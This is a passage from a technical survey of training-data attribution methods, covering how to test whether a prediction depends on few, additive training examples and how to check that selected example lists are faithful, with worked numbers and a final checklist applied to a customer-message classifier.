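2. In each group, estimate every example's influence as the average output with the example minus the average output without it. Rank the examples by the absolute size of the first group's estimates.
3. Multiply the second group's estimate for each example by the third group's. Plot the running total of these products in rank order, as a share of their sum.
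4. Fit ordinary least squares to the top k examples, using the second group's networks. Predict the outputs of the third group's networks and plot the error as k grows.

Step 3 uses products because a plot of absolute estimates would mostly show noise, making even a very concentrated prediction look spread out. Suppose each group has 10,000 networks, the output has a standard deviation of 1, the true influences fall off with exponent 2, and the ratio of training noise to data variance is 3.43, as for Vary and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks. The true absolute influences then add up to about 1.5. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.02, so the errors in 50,000 absolute estimates add up to about 800.

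The noise in separate groups of networks is independent, so on average each product equals the squared influence. In this example, the products add up to about 0.9, with an error of roughly 0.09. Ranking the examples with a different group also prevents estimates that are large by chance from inflating the start of the curve.

If the curve rises steeply and then levels off, a few examples account for most of the variance on random subsets. There can still be many small influences, as in the exponent-1 example, and step 4 helps to detect them. Adding an example with influence w to the regression lowers the error by about w²/4, but estimating its coefficient from M networks adds about σ²/M, where σ² is the variance that the regression leaves unexplained. The error therefore stops falling once the remaining influences are below about 2σ/√M, even if thousands of them are real.

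To find out whether the error levels off because of sparsity or noise, we can repeat step 4 with four times as many networks, which halves the smallest useful influence. If the influences decay as a power law with exponent a, the k at which the error stops falling grows by a factor of about 2^(1/a).

| Influences | Growth in k with four times as many networks |
|---|---|
| Exactly sparse, all large enough to detect | None |
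| Exponent 2 | 1.4 times |
| Exponent 1 | 2 times |
| Exponent 0.35 | About 7 times |

If k barely changes, the prediction probably depends on few examples, and k is a reasonable length for the list. If k doubles or more, the length of the list mainly reflects how many networks the experimenter trained.

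## Checking whether the examples' effects add up

Even when a prediction depends on only a few examples, their coefficients may not predict the effect of removing them together. If the examples can replace each other, every coefficient may be close to zero even though removing the whole group would change the prediction.

### What a linear fit leaves out

Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, separate single effects from interactions exactly. Let xᵢ be 1 if a random subset includes example i and 0 if not, where each example enters independently with probability p. Let f be the output for that subset, averaged over the randomness of training. Rescaling the memberships to

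zᵢ = (xᵢ − p)/√(p(1 − p))

gives them mean 0 and variance 1. Any f then has exactly one expansion of the form

f = b₀ + Σ bᵢzᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + Σ bᵢⱼₖzᵢzⱼzₖ + …

with one term for every group of examples. The rest takes three steps.

1. Because the inclusions are independent, every product of z's has mean 0 and variance 1, and different products are uncorrelated. The variance of f is therefore the sum of all the squared b's except b₀².
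2. A linear regression can use only the single zᵢ. The other terms are uncorrelated with them, so the best fit keeps b₀ and the bᵢ exactly as they are.
3. The unexplained variance is the sum of the squared coefficients for pairs, triples and larger groups, plus the variance of the training noise.

Dividing bᵢ by √(p(1 − p)) gives the example's average marginal effect. Saunshi and colleagues also solve the lasso for an unlimited number of networks, where it moves every bᵢ towards zero by the same amount and stops at zero. Interactions therefore cannot make the lasso select an example whose average effect is zero, although with a limited number of networks they act as additional noise. The greater risk is that the lasso leaves out examples that matter mainly through interactions.

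In the four-group model with p = 1/2, the variance of the outcome is 63/256. The four single effects account for 36/256, so even perfect additive scores would explain only 57% of the variance.

### A test with pairs of networks

We can estimate the share of variance due to interactions without fitting any coefficients. We draw a random subset, then make a second by redrawing each example's membership with probability 1/2. We train a network on each, repeat this for many pairs, and compute the covariance of the two outputs. Each zᵢ has correlation 1/2 with its counterpart, so single effects contribute half of their variance to the covariance, pairs a quarter, triples an eighth, and so on.

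The next step is to train pairs of networks on identical subsets with different random seeds. The covariance within these pairs is the whole variance due to the data, without the training noise. If effects add up, the ratio r of the first covariance to this one is 1/2. Otherwise, the share of the variance that comes from interactions lies between 1 − 2r and 2 − 4r. In the four-group model, r is 0.38, so the share should lie between 24% and 47%. Its true value is 43%.

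The number of pairs we need depends on the noise. To estimate 1 − 2r with a standard error of 0.1 when effects are additive, we need roughly 400 pairs of each kind at the noise ratio that Vary and colleagues measured for BERT, and about 9,400 at their typical ratio for CIFAR-10. We can use the same pairs for every prediction.

Saunshi and colleagues use the same principle with several degrees of overlap. The number of networks their method needs depends on the accuracy required, not on the size of the training set. They trained 36,000 networks, each on half of a set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and found that interactions made up less than a tenth of the total for almost half of 1,000 test images.

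However, that total is the average squared margin, which includes the square of the average margin, so the result is weak evidence that the examples' effects add up. If a photograph's margin averages 5 and varies between subsets with a standard deviation of 1, the reported share cannot exceed 1/26, even if interactions cause all of the variation. The linear fit also looked best for images that the networks classified confidently, whether correctly or not. Those images have large average margins, so the choice of denominator alone could produce this pattern.

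A small share of interactions also doesn't guarantee that the linear fit predicts the effect of removing a particular group. A random subset omits k given examples with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Saunshi and colleagues prove that if the fit has a mean squared error of B over all subsets, its average error on the subsets without the group is at most √B/(1 − p)^(k/2). For ten examples and p = 1/2, this bound is 32 times the root-mean-square error over all subsets, and redundant examples come close to reaching it.

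### Redundant examples

Suppose a prediction needs at least one of c copies of a training image. The output is 1 if the subset contains any of them and 0 otherwise. Adding a copy changes the output only if the other c − 1 are all absent, so its coefficient is

(1 − p)^(c − 1)

Removing all the copies always lowers the output from 1 to 0.

| Inclusion probability p | Coefficient with 2 copies | Coefficient with 10 copies | Predicted loss from removing all 10 |
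|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1 |

At p = 0.5, ten copies of an image look irrelevant to the regression, even though they are indispensable as a group. At p = 0.1, the regression identifies them easily but predicts that removing all ten would lower the output by almost four times the true amount. Drawing p uniformly gives the Shapley value, which predicts this total correctly. However, it also predicts that removing five of the ten copies would halve the output, when removing them has no effect.

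The inclusion probability also determines how many networks the search needs. Suppose training noise in the output has a standard deviation of 0.1 and there are 50,000 candidates. By the same rough rule as before, a relevant coefficient must exceed the largest noise among the irrelevant coefficients. Finding the ten copies then takes about 250,000 networks at p = 0.5 and about 400 at p = 0.1. Lin and colleagues' poisoning test had low recall at p = 0.5 for the same reason. With a small p, however, the coefficients describe much less accurate networks.

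If we know which images are near-duplicates, we can include or exclude them as a block. The block then has a single column, and in this example its coefficient is 1 at every p. An unrecognised substitute outside the block would still hide the block's effect.

Recording a different output can also help. Saunshi and colleagues consider a prediction that needs more than half of a set of related examples. When p is above 1/2, the effect of removing a fixed fraction of the set can exceed the sum of the effects of removing each example alone, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number removed. This happens because the probability of the correct label is already close to its maximum, so removing one example barely changes it.

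Log-odds have no maximum. Suppose each of ten helpful examples adds 1.2 to the log-odds of the correct label, which start at −6. With all ten, the probability is 0.998. Removing one lowers it by 0.006, and removing all ten lowers it by 0.995, far more than ten times as much. The log-odds fall by 1.2 and 12, so the effects on them add up exactly. Saunshi and colleagues suggest that this is one reason why datamodels fitted to margins predict removals well. This reasoning holds only if each example adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. If a second copy of an example adds less than the first, the margin is not additive either.

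### An exclusive-or pair

Now suppose the output is 1 if a subset contains exactly one of two examples, and 0 otherwise. Adding the first example raises the output by 1 when the second is absent and lowers it by 1 when the second is present. The first example's coefficient is therefore (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p.

At p = 0.5 both coefficients are zero and all the variance comes from the interaction, so a linear regression can't find either example, however many networks it uses. At p = 0.1 both coefficients are 0.8, and at p = 0.9 both are −0.8. Removing either example from the full training set raises the output by 1, so only the regression with a high p gets even the direction of the effect right.

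An exact exclusive-or is unlikely in practice, but a milder form is plausible, in which an example may help when a better one is absent and interfere when it is present. Running the regression at two inclusion probabilities is a simple check for such effects. If the response is additive, the coefficients agree apart from noise. A coefficient that changes size or sign is evidence of interactions, or of a network that learns differently from less data.

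### Amplification in linear regression

*Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that effects fail to add up even when the trained model is an ordinary linear regression whose rows are the training examples.

Suppose the training data contain c copies of an example with inputs x. Let θ be the fitted coefficients, A the sum of xⱼxⱼᵀ over all training examples j, and h = xᵀA⁻¹x the leverage of one copy, which is how far the fitted value at x moves when that copy's label changes by 1. We can derive the effect of removing all the copies in four steps.

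1. Let r be the prediction minus the label for the copies under the full fit, and r′ the same difference after a refit without them, with new coefficients θ′.
2. In least squares, the errors multiplied by the inputs sum to zero over the training data. Writing this down for both fits and subtracting gives A(θ′ − θ) = c·r′·x.
3. Multiplying by xᵀA⁻¹ gives r′ − r = ch·r′, so r′ = r/(1 − ch).
4. The coefficients therefore change by A⁻¹x·cr/(1 − ch). Removing one copy changes them by A⁻¹x·r/(1 − h).

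The two changes have the same direction, so for any prediction the ratio of the group's effect to a single copy's effect is

c(1 − h)/(1 − ch)

If five copies of an example have a leverage of 0.15 each, removing all five has 5 × 0.85/0.25 = 17 times the effect of removing one, while additivity predicts 5 times. At a leverage of 0.19, it has 81 times the effect. The remaining copies hold the fit in place until the last one is removed. Hu and colleagues call this amplification.

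Amplification is strong only when a few examples largely determine the fit in some direction. The leverages of all training examples add up to the number of coefficients, so with 512 last-layer features and 50,000 images, the average leverage is about 0.01. Five copies of an example with that leverage together have 5.2 times the effect of one. A cluster of unusual images can have much higher leverage, and explanations by examples would be most informative for these images.

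### Cancellation and adaptive selection

Interactions can also make a group's effect smaller than that of one of its members. For example, the straight line that best fits the five points (−2, −1), (−1, 0), (0, −1), (1, 6) and (2, −4) predicts 0 everywhere. We are allowed to remove two points, and we want to raise the line's prediction at x = 0 as much as possible.

| Points removed | Prediction at x = 0 |
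|---|---|
| (2, −4) | 2.00 |
| (−2, −1) | 0.50 |
| (0, −1) | 0.25 |
| (2, −4) and (−2, −1) | 1.67 |
| (2, −4) and (0, −1) | 3.29 |

Removing the two points with the largest single effects raises the prediction by 1.67, less than removing (2, −4) alone. The point (−2, −1) lies below the original line, so removing only that point raises the prediction. Once (2, −4) is removed, the line becomes steeper and passes below (−2, −1), so removing (−2, −1) as well lowers the prediction. Hu and colleagues call this cancellation. They prove that, in their setting, if two particular examples have nonzero cross-leverage (the effect of one example's label on the fit at the other), some choice of labels makes one-pass selection fail.

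The adaptive greedy algorithm removes the most influential example, refits the model, recalculates every effect and repeats. Here it removes (2, −4) and then (0, −1), which has the largest effect after refitting, and so finds the best pair. Hu and colleagues prove that the algorithm solves their cancellation problem for pairs if the most influential single example belongs to the best pair.

The algorithm doesn't solve amplification. If a cluster of five copies has the largest joint effect but another example has the largest single effect, the first step selects that example, and no later step can undo that selection.

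In experiments with linear regression, logistic regression and a two-layer network for handwritten digits, adaptive selection had a larger average effect than one-pass selection at every group size. It also had the larger effect on more of the individual test examples. But adaptive selection requires retraining. Hu and colleagues averaged five networks to reduce noise, so an exact version that selects 50 examples would require training about 250 networks for a single prediction.

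Hu and colleagues also question the LDS, since a method may score well by sharing the additive assumption rather than by attributing better. The ten-copy example supports them, because at p = 0.5, testing on random subsets barely penalizes scores that give all ten copies zero influence.

### When a nonlinear response does no harm

Support recovery still works for some nonlinear responses. In a single-index model, the response depends on the inputs only through one weighted sum, y = g(wᵀx), possibly with noise, where g is an unknown function.

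For independent Gaussian columns, a short argument shows why a linear fit still works. Split the inputs into a part along w and a part perpendicular to it. The two parts are independent, and the response depends only on the first. The perpendicular part is therefore uncorrelated with the response, and the best linear fit is a multiple of w. If w has length 1, the multiple is

μ = E[g(Z)·Z], where Z is a standard Gaussian variable

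*The generalized Lasso with non-linear observations* (Plan and Vershynin, 2015) shows that the lasso works on such data as it would on linear data with slope μ and additional noise of variance E[(g(Z) − μZ)²]. If g records only whether the sum is positive (+1) or negative (−1), μ is 0.80 and the noise variance is 0.36. The lasso itself doesn't have to change, but it needs more measurements. Simulations in *The LASSO with Non-linear Measurements is Equivalent to One With Linear Measurements* (2015) closely match this result.

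These results bound the estimation error. Neykov, Liu and Cai (2015), in *L1-Regularized Least Squares for Support Recovery of High Dimensional Single Index Models*, prove that the lasso also recovers the support and the signs, up to flipping all the signs together. They assume Gaussian columns that satisfy the irrepresentable condition and more measurements than a constant times k log(p − k), where p is the number of columns. The multiple μ must also be nonzero. Any increasing g gives a positive μ, but g(Z) = Z² gives zero because a sum and its negative then produce the same response.

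Membership columns contain only two values, so these theorems do not apply to them directly. But for independent inclusion we can work out what an unlimited number of networks would show. Let s be the weighted sum over all the other examples in the subset. The coefficient of example i is the average of

g(s + wᵢ) − g(s)

If wᵢ is zero, so is the coefficient. If g is strictly increasing, the coefficient has the same sign as wᵢ. The linear fit therefore identifies the right examples at every inclusion probability, even though its predictions may be poor. The sizes of the coefficients are less reliable, though they are roughly proportional to the weights when each weight is small compared with the spread of s. The coefficients can be too small to detect when g is nearly flat over most subsets. For example, the output never falls as the number of the ten copies included grows, yet each copy's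 coefficient is 0.002.

Retraining does not always follow a single weighted sum. The four-group model succeeds with groups 1 and 3 or with groups 2 and 4, but fails with groups 1 and 2 or with groups 3 and 4. If success required a weighted sum above some threshold, the weights of the two successful pairs would add up to more than those of the two failing pairs. But both totals count each of the four groups once, so they are equal, and no such weights exist.

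Similarity between examples causes the same difficulty, because the joint effect of several examples depends on which of them resemble each other, and a single weight per example cannot represent this. In a single-index model, two examples with equal weights are interchangeable in every subset. In a real training set, one picture of a red ferry may replace another but not a picture of a grey warship, even if all three have the same average effect on the prediction for a photograph of a ship.

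### Methods that model interactions

Recent methods add interactions to the scores, each in a different way. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, extend influence functions. An ordinary influence function estimates how removing example i would shift the parameters by some amount δᵢ, then multiplies that shift by the slope of the target, such as a loss on test data. Heo and colleagues also include the target's curvature H:

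effect of removing S ≈ Σ (slope · δᵢ) + ½ Σ δᵢᵀHδⱼ

The second sum runs over all pairs in S, including each example paired with itself. For a logistic regression, similar examples with the same label are redundant, while similar examples with different labels complement each other.

They tested the method on six combinations of datasets and models by removing groups of similar examples, usually 400 at a time, and retraining. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was higher than for ordinary influence functions in all six cases, by up to 0.67. The effects were on the average test loss, so the experiment does not show how well the method explains individual predictions.

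This formula still treats the parameter shifts themselves as additive. If the target is a linear regression's prediction, its curvature is zero, so the second sum is zero too. The method would then predict that removing five copies has five times the effect of removing one, but the true factor can be 17.

Heo and colleagues used their influence method to select 13,534 of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, a language model. Their method had the best result on five of seven tasks and averaged 66.9, compared with 63.0 for random selection and 57.3 for additive influence. It needed almost no more compute than additive influence, since both took about 31 GPU-hours. The selection is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the best set.

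*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* measures the change in a prediction's uncertainty instead of the change in output. It approximates the network with a Gaussian process, which attaches a variance to each prediction, and calculates how much the prediction's entropy rises when a set of examples is missing. This rise, called information loss, is hard to optimise, so the paper switches to information gain, the fall in entropy from training on the chosen set alone. Information gain has diminishing returns, so greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

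Information loss resembles a test of whether examples are necessary, while information gain resembles a test of whether they are sufficient. With ten copies of an example, greedy selection by information gain tends to choose one copy and then choose different examples, since a second copy adds little. The resulting list is varied and may be sufficient, but removing it from the training data leaves nine copies.

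The justification for the switch is that the two criteria agree when the assumed observation noise is large, but in that limit both reduce to a sum of separate scores. If an example's similarity to itself is 1 and the noise variance is v, a second copy of the example adds v/(v + 2) times as much as the first. That is 5% for v = 0.1 but 98% for v = 100, so the method avoids redundancy only when v is small, where the approximation is least accurate. The scores also ignore labels and have no sign, so a mislabelled image can rank as high as a correctly labelled one.

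A more direct remedy is to give each interaction its own column. With 50,000 examples there are 1.25 billion pairs, but the number of networks in Wainwright's threshold depends on the logarithm of the number of columns, and that logarithm less than doubles. The difficulty is computational, since a table for 300,000 networks would have almost 4 × 10¹⁴ entries.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) avoids building this table. It fits a large set of small decision trees to the outputs, calculates the trees' interaction coefficients exactly, and keeps the largest. Butler and colleagues applied it to 60 test photographs, using the 300,000 CIFAR-10 networks that Ilyas and colleagues had already trained. The redundant pairs they found contain images that closely resemble the photograph, and the complementary groups often combine images of different classes. They show these groups as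 pictures but do not report accuracy on new networks for this experiment, so it remains unclear how much the interactions improve the predictions.

The trees work best when the members of an interaction also have detectable effects on their own or in smaller groups. Butler and colleagues found this pattern when they masked words and image patches in the inputs of trained models, but they did not test it for training examples. In simulations where only groups of five had effects, the trees did worse. An exclusive-or pair at p = 0.5 is the smallest such case, because neither example has an average effect on its own that would lead a tree to split on it first.

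Strong redundancy is difficult for a different reason. At p = 0.5, the expansion of the ten-copy response has 1,023 coefficients besides the constant, one for every group of copies, all of the same size (about 0.001). The response is simple to describe, but its expansion is not sparse, so a method that searches for a few large interactions would miss it, as the lasso does.

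## Testing whether the selected set is faithful

Even when a prediction is sparse and additive, the ten examples selected to explain it can be the wrong ones, so the list itself needs testing. *IAEval*, by Gu, Shen and colleagues, sets four requirements for selected training examples: sufficiency, completeness, stability and plausibility. Retraining can test all of these except plausibility, which depends on human judgement.

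### Agreement on new inputs

A reconstruction should match the network on inputs that the fit did not use. The comparison should cover the scores of all classes, not only the top class. It also needs a baseline, which comes from replacing the selected examples with random ones from the same classes, refitting the weights and measuring the agreement again.

A poor match is enough to reject the list. Many other lists may match equally well, however, so a good match does not single out these examples. It also provides no evidence about what would happen if the model were retrained.

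### Prediction on unused subsets

For a retraining regression, the equivalent test is to train networks on new random subsets and compare their outputs with the regression's predictions. The subsets have to be new because, when Ilyas and colleagues estimated influences from differences of averages, the predictions were clearly better on the subsets used to make the estimates than on others.

Randomness between training runs limits the correlation, however good the predictions are. With R runs per subset, the formula of Vary and colleagues caps the Pearson correlation at 1/√(1 + λ/R), where λ is the noise ratio. Averaging more runs raises this ceiling. At the median ratios they measured, it is:

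| Runs per subset | CIFAR-10 (λ = 3.43) | GPT-2 on Wikipedia text (λ = 0.39) | BERT on question answering (λ = 0.19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

With a fixed budget, more runs per subset mean fewer subsets. Vary and colleagues prove an error bound for plain averaging that shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/3), where N is the total number of networks. Halving that bound therefore takes eight times as many networks. With their two-run correction for noise, the bound shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/2), so halving it takes only four times as many.

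Using few subsets also biases the Spearman correlation towards zero. For Gaussian data and ten subsets, a true correlation of 0.50 is estimated as 0.46 on average, and averaging over many photographs does not remove the bias. Vary and colleagues apply a classical correction. On CIFAR-10, using 32 subsets with the correction was as accurate as using 96 without it.

Fixing the random choices in training removes the noise ceiling. With them fixed and a random 1% of CIFAR-10 left out, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom reached an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. The method can still fail on long training runs. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports an LDS of only 0.17 to 0.22 for the full training of a model with 86 million parameters, but 0.86 to 0.99 for 100-step stretches of training a larger one.

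### Why the LDS cannot settle the question

Suppose effects add up, and the ten most influential images account for 4% of the variance that the choice of data causes. Two sets of scores show how little the LDS reveals about these ten:

- Scores that are exactly right for the other 49,990 images but zero for these ten have a correlation of √0.96 = 0.98 with the average outputs.
- Scores that are exactly right for these ten and zero for all other images have a correlation of √0.04 = 0.20. With one CIFAR-10 network per subset, noise lowers it to about 0.10.

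The scores that miss all ten images therefore get the almost perfect result, while the scores that identify all ten get the poor one.

The LDS also doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten leaves the LDS unchanged but makes every predicted removal effect ten times as large. Random subsets seldom leave out all ten images together, so the LDS hardly tests what happens when they are all removed.

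Interactions can produce a poor LDS even when the scores are exact. Heidari and colleagues calculate that each group in the four-group model has a Shapley value of 1/4. The scores of any two groups therefore add to 1/2, although four of the six pairs succeed and two fail. Because the prediction is the same for every pair, the LDS is undefined. In one of their retraining experiments with eight groups, a nonlinear model's direct predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the outcomes. Reducing the same model to one score per group lowered the correlation to 0.39.

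### Removing the set

We can test whether the selected examples matter by removing them all, retraining several times, and comparing the average output with that of networks trained on all the data. We then repeat this for random sets of the same size with the same labels. If the selected set were no different from a random one, it would have a larger effect than all of 19 random sets with probability 1 in 20. With 20 runs with the set removed and 20 on all the data, the standard error of the difference in average output is about a third of the output's standard deviation across runs.

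The measured effect should also be close to the predicted effect, which is the sum of the coefficients. A set can easily have a larger effect than random sets and still differ from its predicted effect by a factor of two, which would be evidence of interactions between the training examples.

A large effect from removing ten examples shows that the set as a whole matters, but two of them could account for the effect while the other eight are irrelevant. Returning each example to the training data in turn can identify the irrelevant ones, though it takes ten more rounds of retraining. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) uses a related measure, the number of removals needed to flip a prediction, and calls this the brittleness test.

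A small effect is harder to interpret because the remaining training data may contain substitutes for the removed examples. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) gives the example of attributes, such as eyeglasses, that appear in more than half of a collection of portraits. Removing half the data still leaves many examples of the attribute, and the output may change sharply only once enough of them are gone.

### Training on the set alone

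Training on the selected examples tests whether they are sufficient, but a short list usually leaves out some classes entirely. Heo and colleagues trained digit classifiers on 500 to 5,000 selected images and found that subsets missing some classes produced poor classifiers for that reason alone.

A fairer design adds the selected examples to a small random background set that contains every class, and compares this with the same background plus random examples that have the same labels as the selected ones. If the background alone gives the right label, it is better to compare margins than predicted labels. Because the result depends on the background, the claim should be that the selected examples are sufficient together with data of that kind.

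Retraining may not be necessary for every candidate set. *Towards Faithful Data Selection* (2026) uses a single early checkpoint to estimate a bound on the faithfulness gap of networks trained on a subset. The estimate correlated with the measured gap at 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.80 on CIFAR-100. Its subsets are meant for training whole classifiers, so the result may not extend to lists of ten training examples.

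### Repeating the selection

Repeating the selection with new subsets and new random seeds shows how much of the list is due to chance. Two random lists of ten from 50,000 examples would share 0.002 examples on average, so even one shared example is unlikely to be a coincidence.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many examples could have been selected. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. If two lists of ten share four examples, the estimated pool is 10 × 10/4 = 25. The true pool is probably larger, because the formula assumes that every example in it is equally likely to be selected.

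Like stability selection, repeating the selection protects only against errors from random sampling. It is therefore more informative for retraining regressions, where new subsets produce new columns, than for reconstructions, where the same wrong example can be selected every time because it resembles the right one. Near-duplicates should count as matches when measuring the overlap between selected sets if the explanation treats them as interchangeable.

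### Recovering planted examples

When researchers plant training examples to cause a behaviour, as Lin and colleagues did in their poisoning tests, they know which examples the method should select, which they don't know for ordinary predictions. If they plant the examples before drawing the subsets, they can test recovery using the networks already trained on those subsets. Planting behaviours of different strengths shows how weak an influence the method can detect.

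Success shows that the whole procedure can work on that training set, but not that the list for an ordinary prediction is faithful. Practical benchmarks have a similar limit. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) evaluates attribution methods for language models by how well they select training data, filter toxic or biased text and trace facts. Methods can do well at these tasks without explaining a given output.

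### Selection relevance

These tests usually take too much computation for large language models, but the gradient test that Schoenegger and Roth published in January 2026 avoids retraining. It produces a selection relevance score in decibels, calculated from the squared length of the gradient to be reproduced divided by the squared error, both averaged over cases. A guess of zero scores 0 dB, and each additional 10 dB means a tenth of the squared error.

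They fine-tuned three language models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, then selected 1, 5, 10 or 25 of about 86,600 training examples for each of 1,000 test texts. Two gradient-based estimators, DataInf and LESS, ranked the examples by influence, and BM25, a standard search formula, ranked them by shared words. The simplest strategies took the most helpful, most harmful, most influential or least influential examples. Others, including the earlier methods DIVINE and AIDE, also rewarded variety or coverage. The scores for ten examples, in decibels, include:

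| Selection | DataInf | LESS | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential | −22.9 | −22.3 | 22.2 |
| Influence combined with coverage | −20.3 | −20.2 | 30.0 |
| DIVINE, most influential | −17.3 | −19.6 | 23.8 |
| Random | −2.6 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| Least influential | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1.0 |

Taking the top-ranked examples therefore worked well with BM25 but poorly with the gradient-based estimators. Coverage helped in both cases, but the gradient-based lists still did worse than random ones.

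Schoenegger and Roth argue that a high rank for the least influential examples is desirable when an explanation is meant to support the prediction. But a score of −0.1 dB means an error about 3% larger than guessing zero would give. An average of near-zero gradients would score about the same, so the score is no reason to show such examples.

The way they choose the weights may also penalise top-ranked lists. They find the best unrestricted weights and move them to the nearest non-negative weights that sum to one, which are not necessarily the best permitted weights. If two selected gradients are almost identical, the unrestricted weights can be huge and opposite, such as 1,000 and −999, and the adjustment then puts all the weight on one example. BM25's error of below 1% is surprisingly small for ten texts that only share words with the test text, so near-copies of the test text probably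 contribute to the low error.

To validate the score, they trained each model for one step on the selected examples and measured whether this made its original output more likely than a step on random examples did. The correlation with selection relevance was 0.09 overall and 0.58 among lists that scored above 0 dB. Within that group, it was between 0.48 and 0.53 for BM25 but negative for DataInf and LESS on all three models. The score therefore gives a reason to compare any list with random examples and with a keyword search, but there is little reason yet to trust it for judging gradient-based lists.

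### Verifying someone else's scores

A person who receives attribution scores may be unable to train thousands of networks to check them. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Neel and Pawelczyk, August 2025) describes a protocol in which a prover calculates the scores and a verifier with much less computing power checks them.

The protocol compares the scores' prediction error on random subsets with the lowest error that any additive scores could achieve. Without this comparison, the verifier does not know how low the error could be. For example, a prover who pays contributors according to their scores could halve all the scores to save money. An error of 0.22 might look acceptable to a verifier who doesn't know that 0.022 was possible.

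1. The verifier draws random training subsets, assigns each a random seed and sends them to the prover. Their number is proportional to 1/ε³, where ε is the tolerance.
2. The prover trains a network on each subset and returns the networks with the scores.
3. The verifier secretly picks a sample of the subsets, proportional in size to 1/ε², and retrains those networks. If any differs from the prover's version, the verifier rejects everything.
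4. The verifier estimates the scores' error, which takes another number of runs proportional to 1/ε². The prover's networks provide an estimate of the lowest possible error, through the overlapping-subset method of Saunshi and colleagues.
5. The verifier accepts the scores if the two errors are close enough.

The number of runs does not grow with the dataset because the verifier estimates only averages over random subsets, and the precision of those estimates depends on how many subsets it draws. The reliability of the spot checks likewise depends on how many it makes. If the prover has falsified 1% of the networks, 300 random checks have only a 5% chance of missing every falsified one. A few undetected falsifications cannot shift the estimate of the lowest error by much. Each run still takes longer on a larger dataset, and the proof assumes that outputs are bounded and that both parties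 can reproduce the training.

If a verifier accepts a set of scores, their mean squared error is, with high probability, within ε of the best possible, but this doesn't guarantee that a short list of the most influential images is correct. When each image's membership is coded as ±1 and its inclusion probability is 1/2, the extra error equals the sum of the squared differences between the submitted coefficients and the best ones. If the variance due to the data is 1 and the ten most influential images account for 4% of it, setting all ten coefficients to zero adds an error of 0.04, so a verifier with a tolerance of 0.05 could accept those scores.

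### Classifiers that decide from training examples

Another option is to replace the network's last layer with a classifier whose decisions come directly from training examples. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease fit three such classifiers to a trained network's features:

- **Nearest neighbours** takes a vote among the most similar training examples.
- **A decision tree** takes a vote among the training examples in the same leaf.
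- **L-means** divides the training examples into two or three clusters and assigns the label of the closest one.

An explanation that shows all the examples that voted is faithful by construction. The classifiers were also about as accurate as the original networks. The table gives the range over three language models, with changes in percentage points.

| | Detecting toxic statements | Judging whether one sentence follows from another |
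|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the original networks | 80.9% to 82.8% | 90.3% to 91.8% |
| Change with nearest neighbours | 0.0 to +1.0 | −0.8 to +0.1 |
| Change with a decision tree | −0.2 to +0.3 | −0.9 to +0.2 |
| Change with L-means | −1.0 to −0.2 | −2.8 to −0.1 |

Using DeBERTa's features, the decision tree found only 62% of toxic statements, compared with 74% for the original network, a substantial loss that can't be seen from accuracy alone.

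A few neighbours can fully account for a vote without being necessary for the result, because other training examples can often easily replace them. For nearest neighbours, Su and colleagues could always find a set of examples whose removal changed the decision, but its median size was 211 for toxic statements and about 78 for sentence pairs. For L-means on toxic statements, the median was 6,377, more than 90% of the training set.

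These explanations apply to the new classifier, which can disagree with the network it replaces. They also do not explain the features that make two texts neighbours, and the removal tests kept those features fixed. The approach suits people who can let the new classifier make the decisions, but it cannot explain a decision the original network has already made.

### The checks in one table

| Condition | How to check it | Sign that it fails | What to do next |
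|---|---|---|---|
| The columns differ enough | Compute the largest cosine; for a candidate set from another source, compute the signed sums | A signed sum close to or above 1 | Centre the columns and train more networks; in a reconstruction, merge near-duplicates |
| Few examples matter | Rank, estimate and test on separate groups of networks | The useful length of the list grows with the number of networks | Claim only the largest influences, or explain with groups |
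| Effects add up | Train pairs of networks on overlapping and identical subsets | The ratio of covariances is well below 1/2 | Treat substitutes as a block, or model interactions |
| The noise is low enough | Train twice on the same subsets; plant examples | Noise dominates the variance, or the method misses planted examples | Train more networks, or fix the random choices |
| The selection is repeatable | Select again with new subsets and seeds | Little overlap | Keep only the examples that recur |
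| The set is necessary | Remove it, and remove random sets with the same labels | The effect is no larger than for random sets, or far from the prediction | Look for substitutes and remove them too |
| The set is sufficient | Train on it with a small background | It does no better than random examples with the same labels | Add examples, or drop the claim |

Suppose a company's small classifier, trained on 5,000 customer messages, marks a new message as urgent. The developers train 4,000 networks on random halves of the data and use a lasso to select ten messages. After refitting, eight of the messages raise the margin by about 0.2 each and the other two by about 0.05. The developers then work through the table.

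| Check | Result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Columns | The largest cosine is 0.085, which guarantees recovery of only 6 examples, but the largest signed sum for the ten is 0.19 | The columns are different enough |
| Repeated selection | A second batch of 4,000 networks gives the same eight messages and one new one | Drop the two weak messages |
| Additivity and noise | With 1,000 pairs of each kind, the covariance ratio is 0.48 and the noise ratio is 0.25 | Interactions probably cause less than a fifth of the variance |
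| Prediction | The eight messages' scores have a correlation of 0.63 with the second batch's outputs, or 0.71 after correction for noise | The eight account for half of the variance due to the data |
| Planted examples | The lasso finds all three planted messages | The method can detect effects of that size |
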